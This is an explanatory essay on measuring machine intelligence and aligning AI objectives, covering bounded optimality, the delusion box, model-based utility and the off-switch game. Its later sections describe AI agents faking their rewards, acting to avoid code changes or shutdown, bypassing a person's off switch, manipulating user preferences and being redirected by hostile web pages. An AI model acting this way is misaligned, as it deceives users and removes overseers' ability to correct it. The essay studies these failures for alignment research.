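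The number of bits also depends on what would have happened without the agent. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such proposals, therefore includes a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes a default action. If the airline would have put the traveller on the best route half the time anyway, booking that route is worth 1 bit instead of 10.

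One of Yudkowsky's readers raised a harder case, in which two programs each output ten million binary digits. In the first program's output, no two neighbouring digits may differ. Only all zeros and all ones qualify, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. The second program's output must play as a nice song. Many more outputs qualify, so success is worth fewer bits, even though the second program is hard to write and a beginner could write the first. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because we see the short solution at once. Someone who tried outputs at random, and learned only whether each had passed, would find it harder than the second. That is true, but it means bits measure how rare a success is rather than how much intelligence it took.

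### Dividing by resources

Money can buy rare successes too, so Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" excludes specialists such as bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams. A human who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" means dividing optimisation power by the resources used. *What is Intelligence?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, gives the reason. If two agents are equally good at getting what they want but one needs far more resources, the other seems to be doing it more intelligently.

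Dividing by resources gives strange results if we take it literally. An agent that guesses at random and keeps its best guess needs about 1,024 guesses on average to reach 10 bits, and about a million to reach 20. That is roughly 0.01 bits per guess for the shorter run and 0.00002 for the longer one. The agent uses the same method both times but comes out about 500 times less intelligent when it runs for longer.

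The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing by resources "makes little sense". He suggested a production function, a formula that relates a system's output on a task to each of its inputs. We could then ask how much better the system would do with more memory or more time. Yudkowsky conceded that dividing was "a very naive method". In his example, one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing steps and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get the same number of bits per step, but the second mind is probably better designed, since an 80-bit result is about a trillion times rarer than a 40-bit one.

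He wasn't satisfied with production functions either. To combine different inputs we need to know what each is worth, and economists usually look at market prices, which only reflect what buyers think the inputs are worth. If a mind values one unit of memory as much as two units of processor time, memory may really be worth twice as much, or the mind may use its processor badly.

But he didn't want to ignore resources, because natural selection might then look as intelligent as human engineers. Natural selection has had 3.85 billion years to work with, and he thinks engineers with that much time and as many experiments would make far better products. He suggested we might have to settle for a partial ordering. If one agent does better than another with the same resources, it is more intelligent, but if it does better with more resources, we may not be able to rank them. A partial ordering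 doesn't give each agent a score, but it lets us compare the billionaire with who she was before the gift, by giving both the same amount of money.

### The twenty notes

These measures don't account for luck. The winner of a raffle with 1,024 tickets gets 10 bits for the price of one ticket, so she looks both powerful and efficient. Legg and Hutter use a game to show the problem with judging intelligence by results like this.

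A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks "Yes or No?" If the player says yes, he gives her the note, and if she says no, he keeps it. Then he points to the next note. An intelligent player might try both answers a few times, but by the 13th note she will have settled on yes. She doesn't know that the questioner will shoot her if she says yes to the 13th note. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed how the game works might say no to that note and survive.

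Legg and Hutter conclude that "yes" was the most intelligent answer, though not the most successful one. They judge the choice by what the player could have known, as Russell and Norvig do in their example of the pedestrian in Paris.

The player still has to assume something about the 13th note, because the first twelve don't prove that the pattern will continue. Legg and Hutter rely on Occam's razor. "Yes always pays" is simpler than "yes always pays, except that it is fatal on the 13th note". If the exception takes ten more bits to describe, the second rule starts out 1,024 times less likely. A rule that makes *no* fatal on the 13th note is about as simple as one that makes *yes* fatal, so the two risks roughly cancel out. Otherwise, a cautious player might still refuse, since her life is worth far more than 1,024 notes.

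An examiner who watches a single game sees only who survived. To find the better player, she would have to know how each player was thinking or average over many different games, as Legg and Hutter do. Yudkowsky suggests scoring the plan instead of the outcome, by asking what share of the possible plans have an expected utility at least as high as the chosen one. Every raffle ticket has the same chance of winning, so picking the winning one scores 0 bits.

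### Whether resource limits belong in the definition

The definition so far lets an agent take as long as it likes to choose. Several other definitions of intelligence rule this out. Ray Kurzweil's, for example, is about making optimal use of limited resources, including time, and Wang's requires an agent to cope with insufficient resources. Legg and Hutter consider such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that a definition doesn't need to mention limits that are an unavoidable part of reality. If the limits can be avoided, perhaps because someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to say that the resulting machines weren't intelligent. They also imagine a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a human does. We wouldn't call it more intelligent than us just because its brain is much smaller.

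"Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence" says that a key goal of AI is to get the most intelligence out of each unit of computing, but it treats this efficiency as separate from intelligence, much as a car's fuel consumption is separate from its speed. Its measure of intelligence does reward efficient use of data, since an agent that learns from fewer observations starts collecting rewards sooner.

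Comparing a rat with a person gives a good reason not to measure intelligence by dividing ability by resources. A rat's brain weighs about two grams and a human's about 1.3 kilograms, so if the two had the same abilities, dividing by brain weight would make the rat hundreds of times more intelligent.

The claim that limits are superfluous is weaker, because nothing in Legg and Hutter's formula represents them. The agent and the environment take turns, and the agent can take as long as it needs over each one. A program that took a century over each move would score as well as one that made the same moves in a second each. That may be acceptable in a definition of intelligence in the abstract, but people who have to build and run a machine can't ignore how long it takes, since a self-driving car, for example, has to react while the cars around it keep moving.

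A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* argues that Yudkowsky's measure already includes processing time and memory implicitly. That is true when time and memory affect the outcome. If an assistant is still calculating when the plane leaves, the traveller gets a bad outcome and the assistant scores few bits. Legg and Hutter's measure could work the same way if the environment kept running while the agent was thinking.

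### The best program for a given machine

Other researchers made the limits part of the standard itself. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argue that AI had taken perfect rationality as its ideal, which no real system could satisfy, and that this had opened a wide gap between theory and practice. They propose bounded optimality instead. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is the best one its machine can run for the task:

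$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E, U)$$

Here $M$ is the machine, $L_M$ is the set of programs it can run, $E$ is the environment and $U$ is the utility function. $V$ is the expected utility when $M$ runs program $l$ in $E$. AIXI can't be bounded-optimal, because no machine can run it.

Suppose an airline cancels a flight, and an assistant has 60 seconds to rebook the traveller before the airline puts her on a flight the next day, which has utility 0. All the figures are invented. We can choose between three programs:

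- The exact planner always finds the best route, with utility 100. It takes 40 seconds in the 30% of cases that are simple and five minutes in the rest.
- The quick planner takes two seconds and finds a route with an average utility of 85.
- The mixed planner starts with the quick planner's route, keeps searching until 55 seconds have passed, and books the best route it has found. This gives 100 in simple cases and 90 on average in the others.

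| Program | Expected utility | On a machine ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 30 | 100 |
| Quick planner | 85 | 85 |
| Mixed planner | 93 | 100 |

The exact planner makes the best plans, but on the ordinary machine it misses the deadline 70% of the time and scores 0.3 × 100 = 30. The quick planner easily beats it on that machine but loses to it on the faster one. So we can't say which program is better until we know the machine and the deadline.

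The mixed planner is the best of the three on the ordinary machine, but it needs a rule for when to stop searching. It could calculate the ideal stopping time, but that calculation would also take time, so it would have to decide how long to spend on it. CogSci Summaries, a website that summarises research papers, describes an earlier ideal called "Type II" rationality, which takes into account the resources that deliberation uses but requires the agent to manage its deliberation perfectly. Bounded optimality avoids this problem because it judges the program as a whole. A program can use a crude rule like "stop at 55 seconds" and still be optimal if no other program the machine can run would do better.

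Proving that no other program would do better is difficult, but Russell and Subramanian show how to construct bounded-optimal agents for a simple class of machines in a broad class of real-time environments. A conference version by Russell, Subramanian and Parr illustrates the results with a simple model of an automated mail-sorting facility. It also defines a weaker property called asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program has this property if it would match the best program when given a machine some fixed number of times faster, at least on sufficiently hard tasks.

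Bounded optimality is more useful for designing agents than for ranking them, because a less intelligent agent can make better use of its hardware. A thermostat may well run the best program its simple parts allow for keeping a room at 20 degrees, while a large AI system almost certainly doesn't run the best program for its hardware.

### When time and cost are part of the goal

If a system works for someone, that user already wants to avoid waiting and paying too much. We can therefore subtract the wait and the expense from the value of the result, without having to divide by anything.

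Suppose a quick assistant costs 10 cents per search, while a thorough one costs €6 and finds a ticket that is €5 cheaper. For one traveller, the quick assistant is better even if she doesn't mind waiting. For a company sending 40 people on the same trip, the thorough assistant is better because it saves €200 on tickets for the same €6. The better choice depends on how many people are travelling, even though each assistant's capability stays the same.

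One of Yudkowsky's readers defined a resource as something that can serve several goals but, once spent on one, is no longer available for the others. On this definition, the €6 matters because it could have paid for the traveller's lunch. She would lose nothing if the assistant used computing time that nobody else could use, however much it used.

In a footnote, MIRI suggests that a general definition could similarly penalise resource use and give more weight to the goals and environments that matter to us. But somebody has to decide how large the penalty should be. The traveller can decide for herself what a minute of waiting is worth, as she did with the €500 for being late. If she never mentions the cost of searching, an assistant that maximises only the value of her trip has no reason to stop at €6.

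## The machine's objective and what people want

An assistant that spends €6 on searching to save €5 on a ticket does well at its own objective, the value of the trip, but the traveller wanted to save money. Russell calls machines intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives, and beneficial to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve ours. The measures in the last two sections all concern intelligence in this sense, so a machine can score highly on any of them and still be useless or harmful to us.

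The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, gave an early warning about this. He imagined a machine that makes policy by playing a war game. If the game's rules for victory don't match what a country wants, the machine may win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including the country's survival. He compared it to the sorcerer's apprentice, who gets a broom to carry water and nearly drowns. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, remarks on how closely such passages match much later discussions of AI risk.

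Russell calls the usual way of building AI the standard model, in which people define the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. A route finder gets a cost to minimise, and a reinforcement learner gets a reward to maximise. Similarly, control theorists minimise costs, statisticians minimise expected losses, and economists maximise welfare. Russell credits this approach with most of AI's successes but still calls it a mistake. He argues that "success at one's own objectives" is a sensible definition of intelligence for people because their objectives are their own. If we apply it to machines, they will pursue whatever objective we write down, including any errors we make in it.

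In chess this hardly matters, because the rules define exactly what counts as winning. A system that recommends medical treatments has to serve patients, families, doctors, insurers and taxpayers, and nobody can write down in advance what they all want. Russell adds that a capable machine may try to stop people from interfering with its objective. He thinks that if we keep to the standard model, a future in which machines take control is "almost inevitable". People do make mistakes when they state objectives, but his conclusion also requires those mistakes to become more harmful as machines improve.

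### A better search for a worse flight

This can happen with the booking assistant. Suppose the traveller tells it only to minimise the price. It books flight A, which has an expected utility of −240 for her, although flight B has one of −185. Then a programmer improves the search, and the assistant finds flight D, which costs €40 and has a 90% chance of arriving late. D's expected utility for her is −40 − 0.9 × 500 = −490, but the assistant books it because it is the cheapest.

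| Objective | Search | Flight booked | Traveller's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price | Old | A | −240 |
| Lowest price | Better | D | −490 |
| Her utility function | Old | B | −185 |
| Her utility function | Better | B | −185 |

The improved assistant does better on its objective, cutting the price from €90 to €40, but the traveller is 250 worse off. With the right utility function, finding D changes nothing, because the assistant can ignore it. In general, an extra option can't lower the expected utility of the best choice if the assistant has the right utilities and probabilities.

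An assistant with the wrong objective has no such guarantee, but a better search doesn't always make things worse. If the assistant had found a €70 flight with the same 30% risk as A, the traveller would have gained €20. Problems arise when the assistant can lower the price further only by giving up something the traveller values that the price doesn't reflect.

The harm also depends on how wrong the objective is. If the assistant puts the cost of lateness at €250 instead of €500, it books A by mistake but doesn't switch to D when the search improves. It would choose D only if it put that cost below about €83. So a crude objective that includes everything the traveller cares about can be much safer than an exact one that leaves something out. Russell's argument is strongest for omissions, which are also the errors people are least likely to notice.

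### When the agent controls its own reward

An objective can also fail because of how it reaches the agent. Suppose the traveller enters a 1 in a log whenever she arrives on time, and the assistant's reward is whatever the log contains. If the assistant can edit the log, it can get the full reward without booking anything.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this with an imaginary device that they call a delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. They give the box to four versions of an ideal agent modelled on AIXI. One of these maximises a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Let $p$ be the probability that it gives to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward that it expects from doing its job honestly when there is a box. Using the box earns it at least $p$ per step. Not using it earns at most $p\bar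 r + (1-p)$, even if everything goes perfectly in the worlds without a box. So the agent will certainly use the box once

$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work earns 0.8 on average, the agent uses the box by the time it is 83% sure that the box exists. If honest work earns only 0.5, being 67% sure is enough.

Two of the other agents also use the box. The agent whose goal is defined by its observations fakes them, and the agent designed to predict its inputs feeds itself something predictable, much like the agent in the dark room. Only the agent that seeks knowledge mostly leaves the box alone, because it can't learn anything about the world from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau offer these as arguments rather than full proofs, and assume the agent has explored enough to be confident about the box.

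They then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. They argue that, in a simple special case, the best reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. Its reward is already at the maximum, so the only remaining risk is that someone will change its code, which its designers would probably want to do.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead of over its observations. The agent first uses its actions and observations to learn a model, and then works out utility from what the model implies about the world:

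$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

Here $h$ is everything the agent has done and observed, $q$ is its model, and $z$ is a possible history of the parts of the world that it might not see. Suppose the assistant booked A and believes there is a 70% chance that the traveller was on time. Its utility is then 0.7 × (−90) + 0.3 × (−590) = −240, regardless of what the log records.

Hibbard got the idea from thinking about his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are, not what he sees. A delusion would make him worse at looking after them. His main formal example is a world with three switches that follow a fixed cycle, except for a 1% chance of deviating from it at each step. The agent sees two of the switches and gets utility for matching the third. It could overwrite its observations, but then it would miss the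 deviations and match the third switch less often, so it leaves them alone.

Hibbard says that examples like this are not a general proof. In a perfectly predictable world, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation, so it loses this reason not to distort what it observes. The designer must also describe the goal before the agent has learned its model, and hope that a phrase like "John Smith is healthy" will match something in it. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but points out that inaccurate models can cause simpler disasters anyway, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while drying his hair.

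A more basic objection is that the utility function has to depend on the right part of the world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a utility function that depends on the reward after the agent has tampered with it. The tampered reward is also part of the state of the world, so a utility function defined over states can still give the agent an incentive to delude itself. Hibbard's proposal therefore helps only if the designer bases the utility function on states that the agent can't fake.

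Hibbard also proves that, under some usual assumptions, an agent that could change its own utility function would choose not to. This protects the utility function whether it is good or bad. And if the utility depends on what people value, the agent could try to change the people. For example, an assistant might persuade the traveller that she never liked meetings. To prevent this, Hibbard (2015) suggests in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that outcomes at one time be judged by the values people hold at another. If the assistant has to use the values she had before it started talking to her, it gains nothing by persuading her, but it also can't take account of her changing her mind for good reasons.

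### What "what we want" can mean

So far we have assumed that there is a correct utility function for the traveller, and that the only problem is getting the machine to use it. The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that we could align a machine with. They come apart even when the traveller just types "book the cheapest flight":

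1. Her instructions. The assistant books D.
2. Her intentions. She meant the cheapest flight that would get her to the meeting, so it rules out D.
3. Her revealed preferences, meaning what her behaviour suggests she wants. She has often booked 6 a.m. flights, so it books another.
4. Her informed preferences, meaning what she would want if she knew the relevant facts. She hasn't noticed that early flights make her ill, so it books a later one.
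5. Her interests, meaning what is good for her. She is exhausted, so it suggests a phone call instead of a trip.
6. Values, meaning what is morally right. It considers how the flight affects other people too.

Going down this list fixes some mistakes but gives the assistant more room to overrule her. Most people would be glad if the assistant ruled out D, but annoyed if it cancelled the trip for their own good. Gabriel thinks we should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, and that we don't need to discover the true moral principles before we can build machines.

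Russell wants the machine to satisfy people's preferences about complete futures, and to learn about these preferences from what people do. He acknowledges that this is hard. If a chess player makes a losing move, a machine that assumes she is perfectly rational will conclude that she wanted to lose. Preferences also change with experience, so the machine has to decide whether to serve the preferences a person has in 2022 or those she will have in 2035. Like Hibbard, he also worries that the machine might gradually change people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

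Setting the machine's objective is harder when it serves more than one person. Suppose flight B has one seat left, and both Ann and Ben want it. Whoever doesn't get it has to take flight A, which would lower Ann's utility by 55 on her scale and Ben's by 20 on his. An assistant that adds up utilities therefore gives the seat to Ann. But we can multiply all of Ben's utilities by ten without changing any of his choices, as von Neumann and Morgenstern showed. His loss is then 200, and he gets the seat. The assistant needs some way to compare the two scales. It could use the number of euros each person would pay for the seat, but then the seat tends to go to whoever has more money.

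Russell lists other problems that a common scale wouldn't solve. Some people want to be better off than others, so satisfying one means disappointing another. Some people also want bad things. If Ben would enjoy Ann missing her meeting, it isn't obvious that the assistant should count his enjoyment at all.

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target. A ranking of outcomes leaves out much of what people mean by their values, and a single utility function can't represent values that people are unable to compare, such as in the traveller's choice between her sister and the school play. Expected utility theory also doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. They propose that a machine should instead follow norms that suit its social role, negotiated with the help of everyone who has a stake in them. We judge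 a human travel agent in a similar way. We expect her to ask before charging our card and not to lie to the airline for us, but we don't expect her to optimise our whole future.

People will negotiate norms according to what they want, so preferences matter when people choose the rules, but not every time the assistant books a flight. A better defence of preferences is that norms don't settle every choice. No professional standard determines whether the traveller should pay €70 more to cut her risk of being late from 30% to 5%, so the assistant still needs to know how much she minds being late. It seems best to combine the two, using norms to rule out some actions and preferences to choose among the rest. A utility function may not capture this combination exactly, since a fixed limit like the employer's 5% rule can violate the independence axiom.

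A formal approach is possible even when people can't compare some of their values. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) include people who have several utility functions at once and may leave two options unranked. They study machines that maximise human utility, but say they are not endorsing that as the right aim.

### A machine that doesn't know its objective

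Russell proposes to fix the standard model by building machines that follow three principles. As Benavoli and colleagues describe them, the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Researchers call the formal version an assistance game. In the simplest case, the two players are a person and a robot, and the robot's job is to maximise a reward function that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as the two interact. The person knows that the robot is learning, so she can teach it. For example, she can say "I'm giving a speech at two" to let it know how much she would mind being late.

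The assistant's uncertainty about what the traveller wants matters only if it can learn more. Suppose it thinks lateness is equally likely to cost her €500 or €100. If it can't find out which, it might as well use the average, €300, and book B. B is worth −185 if the true cost is €500 and −165 if it is €100, or −175 on average. If the assistant can ask her, it books B when she says €500 and A when she says €100, in which case A is worth −120. The average rises to −152.5, so asking is worth €22.50. Russell calls uncertainty about objectives a surprisingly understudied topic. He accepts that a machine can replace this uncertainty with an average when there is nothing more to learn, but not when it can still get evidence about what people want.

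He also lists some results about such machines. Under certain assumptions about the robot's initial beliefs, having the robot is never worse for the person, on average, than not having it. When the robot doesn't know whether people care about something, it generally avoids changing it. Even a robot that knows nothing about their preferences will still do things that give them more options.

### The off switch

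The best-known result concerns whether a machine will let people switch it off. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason not to, since, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse a robot that can switch itself off, act without giving a person the chance to stop it, or tell her its plan and let her decide whether to switch it off.

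Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to move the traveller to an earlier flight. The move is worth +10 to her if her morning is free and −20 if she has an appointment. The assistant assigns a probability of 0.6 to the first case and 0.4 to the second.

- If it acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it defers and she knows her own diary, she allows the good change and stops the bad one, so the value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

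Deferring is best. The assistant doesn't need any special respect for off switches, because its objective is to achieve what she wants, and she has information that it lacks. The off switch is useful only because she has a reason when she uses it. If lightning switched the assistant off half the time instead, waiting for the lightning would be worth half of −2, or −1, which is worse than the assistant switching itself off.

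Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whichever kind of morning it is. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10(1-e) - 0.4 \times 20e = 6 - 14e$$

This beats switching off only while $e$ is below 3/7, or about 43%. The limit gets much stricter as the assistant becomes more confident that the change is good:

| Probability that the change is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring is best if $e$ is below |
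|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14$e$ | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11$e$ | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1$e$ | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10$e$ | never |

In the first row, the alternative to deferring is switching off, which is harmless. In the other rows, the alternative is acting without asking, so the assistant most confident about what she wants is also the most likely to bypass her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version. If the person always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to the action being good for her and some to it being bad. If the robot has no uncertainty about the action's value, deferring is optimal only if she never makes mistakes. They don't think a robot should always defer. For example, when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool, the right action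 is clear, and it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

They also consider a more realistic kind of error, in which the person mostly gets things wrong when little is at stake. For example, the traveller might turn down the good change 27% of the time but allow the bad one, which matters more, only 12% of the time. Deferring is then worth about 3.4, compared with 3.1 if she made the same overall number of mistakes evenly. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

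$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she allows an action worth $U$, $\pi'(U)$ is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions depend on how good the action is, and this gain is larger when the robot is less sure of $U$. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it equally often but at random.

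Making the robot as uncertain as possible would leave it nearly useless, though it might seem safest. An assistant with no idea what the traveller wanted wouldn't know which flights to ask her about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most valuable when it is exactly as uncertain as its evidence warrants, and that extra uncertainty reduces its value more when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance.

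### When a helpful machine won't defer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a serious limitation of their game, which is that the robot can learn what the person wants only by letting her decide. If the assistant could read her diary, it would get the full 6 without asking. If she makes mistakes 10% of the time, asking is worth only 4.6, so the assistant does better by disabling the switch, reading the diary and deciding for itself. She also does better if it reads the diary correctly, but if it misreads the diary, she can no longer correct it.

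Asking also has to carry no penalty. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) report in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that other researchers have shown that the main results depend on this. An assistant that is 99% sure gains only 0.2 by asking even a perfect judge, so it will go ahead without asking her if the penalty is larger than 0.2.

Garber and colleagues drop a different assumption, that the person knows everything the machine knows. In their example, a person wants to delete some files, and her assistant gets code from another program. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely.

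| Her system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to say no on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and yes on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The expected payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even a perfectly helpful assistant with a perfectly rational user should sometimes act without asking.

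The obvious fix is for the assistant to tell her which type of code it has. She could then make the right choice every time, for a payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if it can tell her everything it has observed. But in some games, giving the person more information, giving the machine less, or letting them exchange a limited amount makes the machine defer less often. This is worrying for advanced AI, which may have far more information than it can explain to anyone. The assistant in the example skips the question for the user's benefit, so the result doesn't show that such a machine would harm people. It does mean that we can't treat a machine's willingness to defer as a simple sign of whether it shares our goals.

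In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) gives two more reasons why a machine might not defer. The argument for deferring treats the person's decision as free information, but a machine might not value learning. Even if it does, it might not learn what people actually prefer. In the booking example, the outcome depends heavily on the assistant's beliefs. Suppose the traveller never makes mistakes about her diary, but the assistant believes she is wrong half the time. It then values deferring at 6 − 7 = −1 and switches itself off. If it is also 90% sure the change is good, it values deferring at 3.5 and acting at 7, so it moves her flight without asking.

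Benavoli and colleagues try to make the game more realistic. They object to an earlier version in which an irrational person always picks the worse option, which in our example would mean $e = 1$ and a value of −8 for deferring. In their version, the person confuses options that are nearly equally good. She sends the robot a set of comparisons, and it uses a standard machine learning method to estimate her utility function. In their illustration, she compares risottos with different amounts of butter, and the robot estimates which amounts she likes. They again find that the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility, and that she has no incentive to lie to it.

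The robot's uncertainty in this version comes from having limited data, as it would in practice. But more comparisons reduce the uncertainty, and with it the robot's reason to defer. Comparisons also reveal only the order of her preferences. The assistant could learn from them that she likes the earlier flight when her morning is free and hates it when she has an appointment, but not that these outcomes are worth +10 and −20. If the bad outcome were worth only −5, acting without asking would be worth +4 instead of −2. To learn these values, the assistant would have to ask her about gambles, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, or assume something about the values from the start.

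Researchers have also asked whether a machine could be indifferent to its off switch without being uncertain about anything. *The shutdown problem* (2024) describes the ideal machine as one that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Its three theorems suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even to their own detriment.

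In every version of the off-switch game, the machine's objective is already to achieve what the person wants. The designers of a real machine would have to give it that objective. Russell says that researchers would need to rebuild search, planning, reinforcement learning and the rest of AI without the assumption that the machine knows its objective.

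## How goals enter AI systems built today

Most of today's AI assistants run on language models, networks that write text one token at a time. Developers train these models in several stages, each with its own score, and the user adds a request after training. So nobody gives the model a single objective at the start, though this has little to do with Russell's proposal.

### Five sources of a goal

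Suppose a company builds the traveller's booking assistant on a language model. Something like a goal gets in at five points.

The developers start with prediction. They collect a vast amount of text and train the network to guess each next token. The penalty for each guess is

$$-\log_2 P(\text{next token})$$

If the text reads "The flight leaves at noon" and the model gave "noon" a probability of 1/4, the penalty is 2 bits. If it gave 1/2, the penalty is 1 bit. This is close to Hutter's digit-guessing task, but with probabilities instead of plain guesses. The developers choose the texts and the penalty, but the people who wrote the texts had many purposes of their own. If a web page gives the wrong departure time, the model gets the lowest penalty by predicting the wrong time.

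Next, the developers pay people to compare pairs of answers, and fit a second network, the reward model, to their choices. The reward model gives each answer a number $r$. The usual formula, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, turns two such numbers into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B has a reward of 1, the formula predicts that raters will prefer answer A 73% of the time. Rewards of 5 and 4 give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. The developers fit the rewards to the raters' choices, and then train the language model to write answers with high rewards.

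The difference in reward between A and B reflects how often people prefer A, not how much better it is. Suppose A books a flight without asking and B asks first. If 73% of raters slightly prefer A and the rest find it alarming, A's reward is still one point higher. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, write that companies also use the "like" and "unlike" buttons in their chatbots, which trains the chatbots to maximise positive engagement, much as social media feeds do. The comparison with social media fits the buttons better than it fits paid raters, who judge other people's conversations by the company's guidelines.

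For mathematics and code, developers can often use an automatic check instead of a reward model. A program compares the model's final answer with the known one, or runs its code against a set of tests. The model tries each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above average more likely. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so the passes are 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below. The engineers who write the check set the goal. Levine imagines a tool that produces a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended, so the proof passes the check but is no use to her.

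Developers also write principles for their models, such as being honest and refusing to help build weapons. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls its document a constitution. One way to train on principles is to have a language model judge which of two answers follows them better. This lets a company state its aims in plain English, without giving each one an exact weight. When honesty and kindness conflict, the judging model's choice between them depends on its own training.

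The traveller's request comes last. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) uses this to distinguish language-model agents from older automatic systems. A thermostat follows a rule its maker fixed in advance, whereas an agent works out a course of action after someone gives it a goal. Foster notes that such goals are often under-specified or conflicting. The request reaches the model as text, together with the company's instructions and any web pages the agent reads. A page that tells visiting agents to book a particular hotel therefore reaches the model in much the same way as the traveller's request, and Foster lists hostile content that redirects an agent among the recurring failures of these systems.

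| Stage | Who sets the goal | What earns a good score |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Developers, through their choice of text | A high probability for the token that comes next |
| Human comparisons | Raters, following the company's guidelines | An answer that raters would probably prefer |
| Automatic checks | Engineers who write the check | A matching answer or passing code |
| Written principles | The company | An answer that a judge finds closer to the principles |
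| The request | The user | Usually nothing, since training is over |

No single utility function is written down in this process. The reward model comes closest, but it covers only one stage, and it scores answers rather than what happens to the traveller afterwards. An engineer can read and correct the quantity that a route finder minimizes, but nobody can yet read an ordering of outcomes from the billions of numbers in a finished language model.

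Russell's standard model still describes each training stage, but it describes the finished assistant much less well. Training in several stages removes the danger of one precisely wrong objective, but the objective at any stage can be misspecified, and a developer who finds an unwanted behavior may not know which stage caused it.

### Intelligence as paid work

If developers can't inspect a model's goal, they can still look at the work it produces. OpenAI's 2018 Charter takes this approach, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most "economically valuable work".

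Like universal intelligence, this definition covers many tasks, but it weights them by what people pay instead of by how short their descriptions are. It gives more weight to nursing, which counted for almost nothing under Legg and Hutter's weights, but it misses unpaid work, such as a son looking after his mother at home. Prices also depend on how much money customers have, and they change over time. If machines made translation almost free, translating well would count for less, although the translations would be just as good.

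OpenAI released a test in this spirit, GDPval, in September 2025. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes how the test's designers picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on computers, from the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, such as preparing a quote for a medical equipment customer. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. Other professionals then compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

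Claude Opus 4.1 led at the launch, Gizmodo reported, with graders judging its work as good as the expert's or better in 47.6% of cases. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score of 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham.

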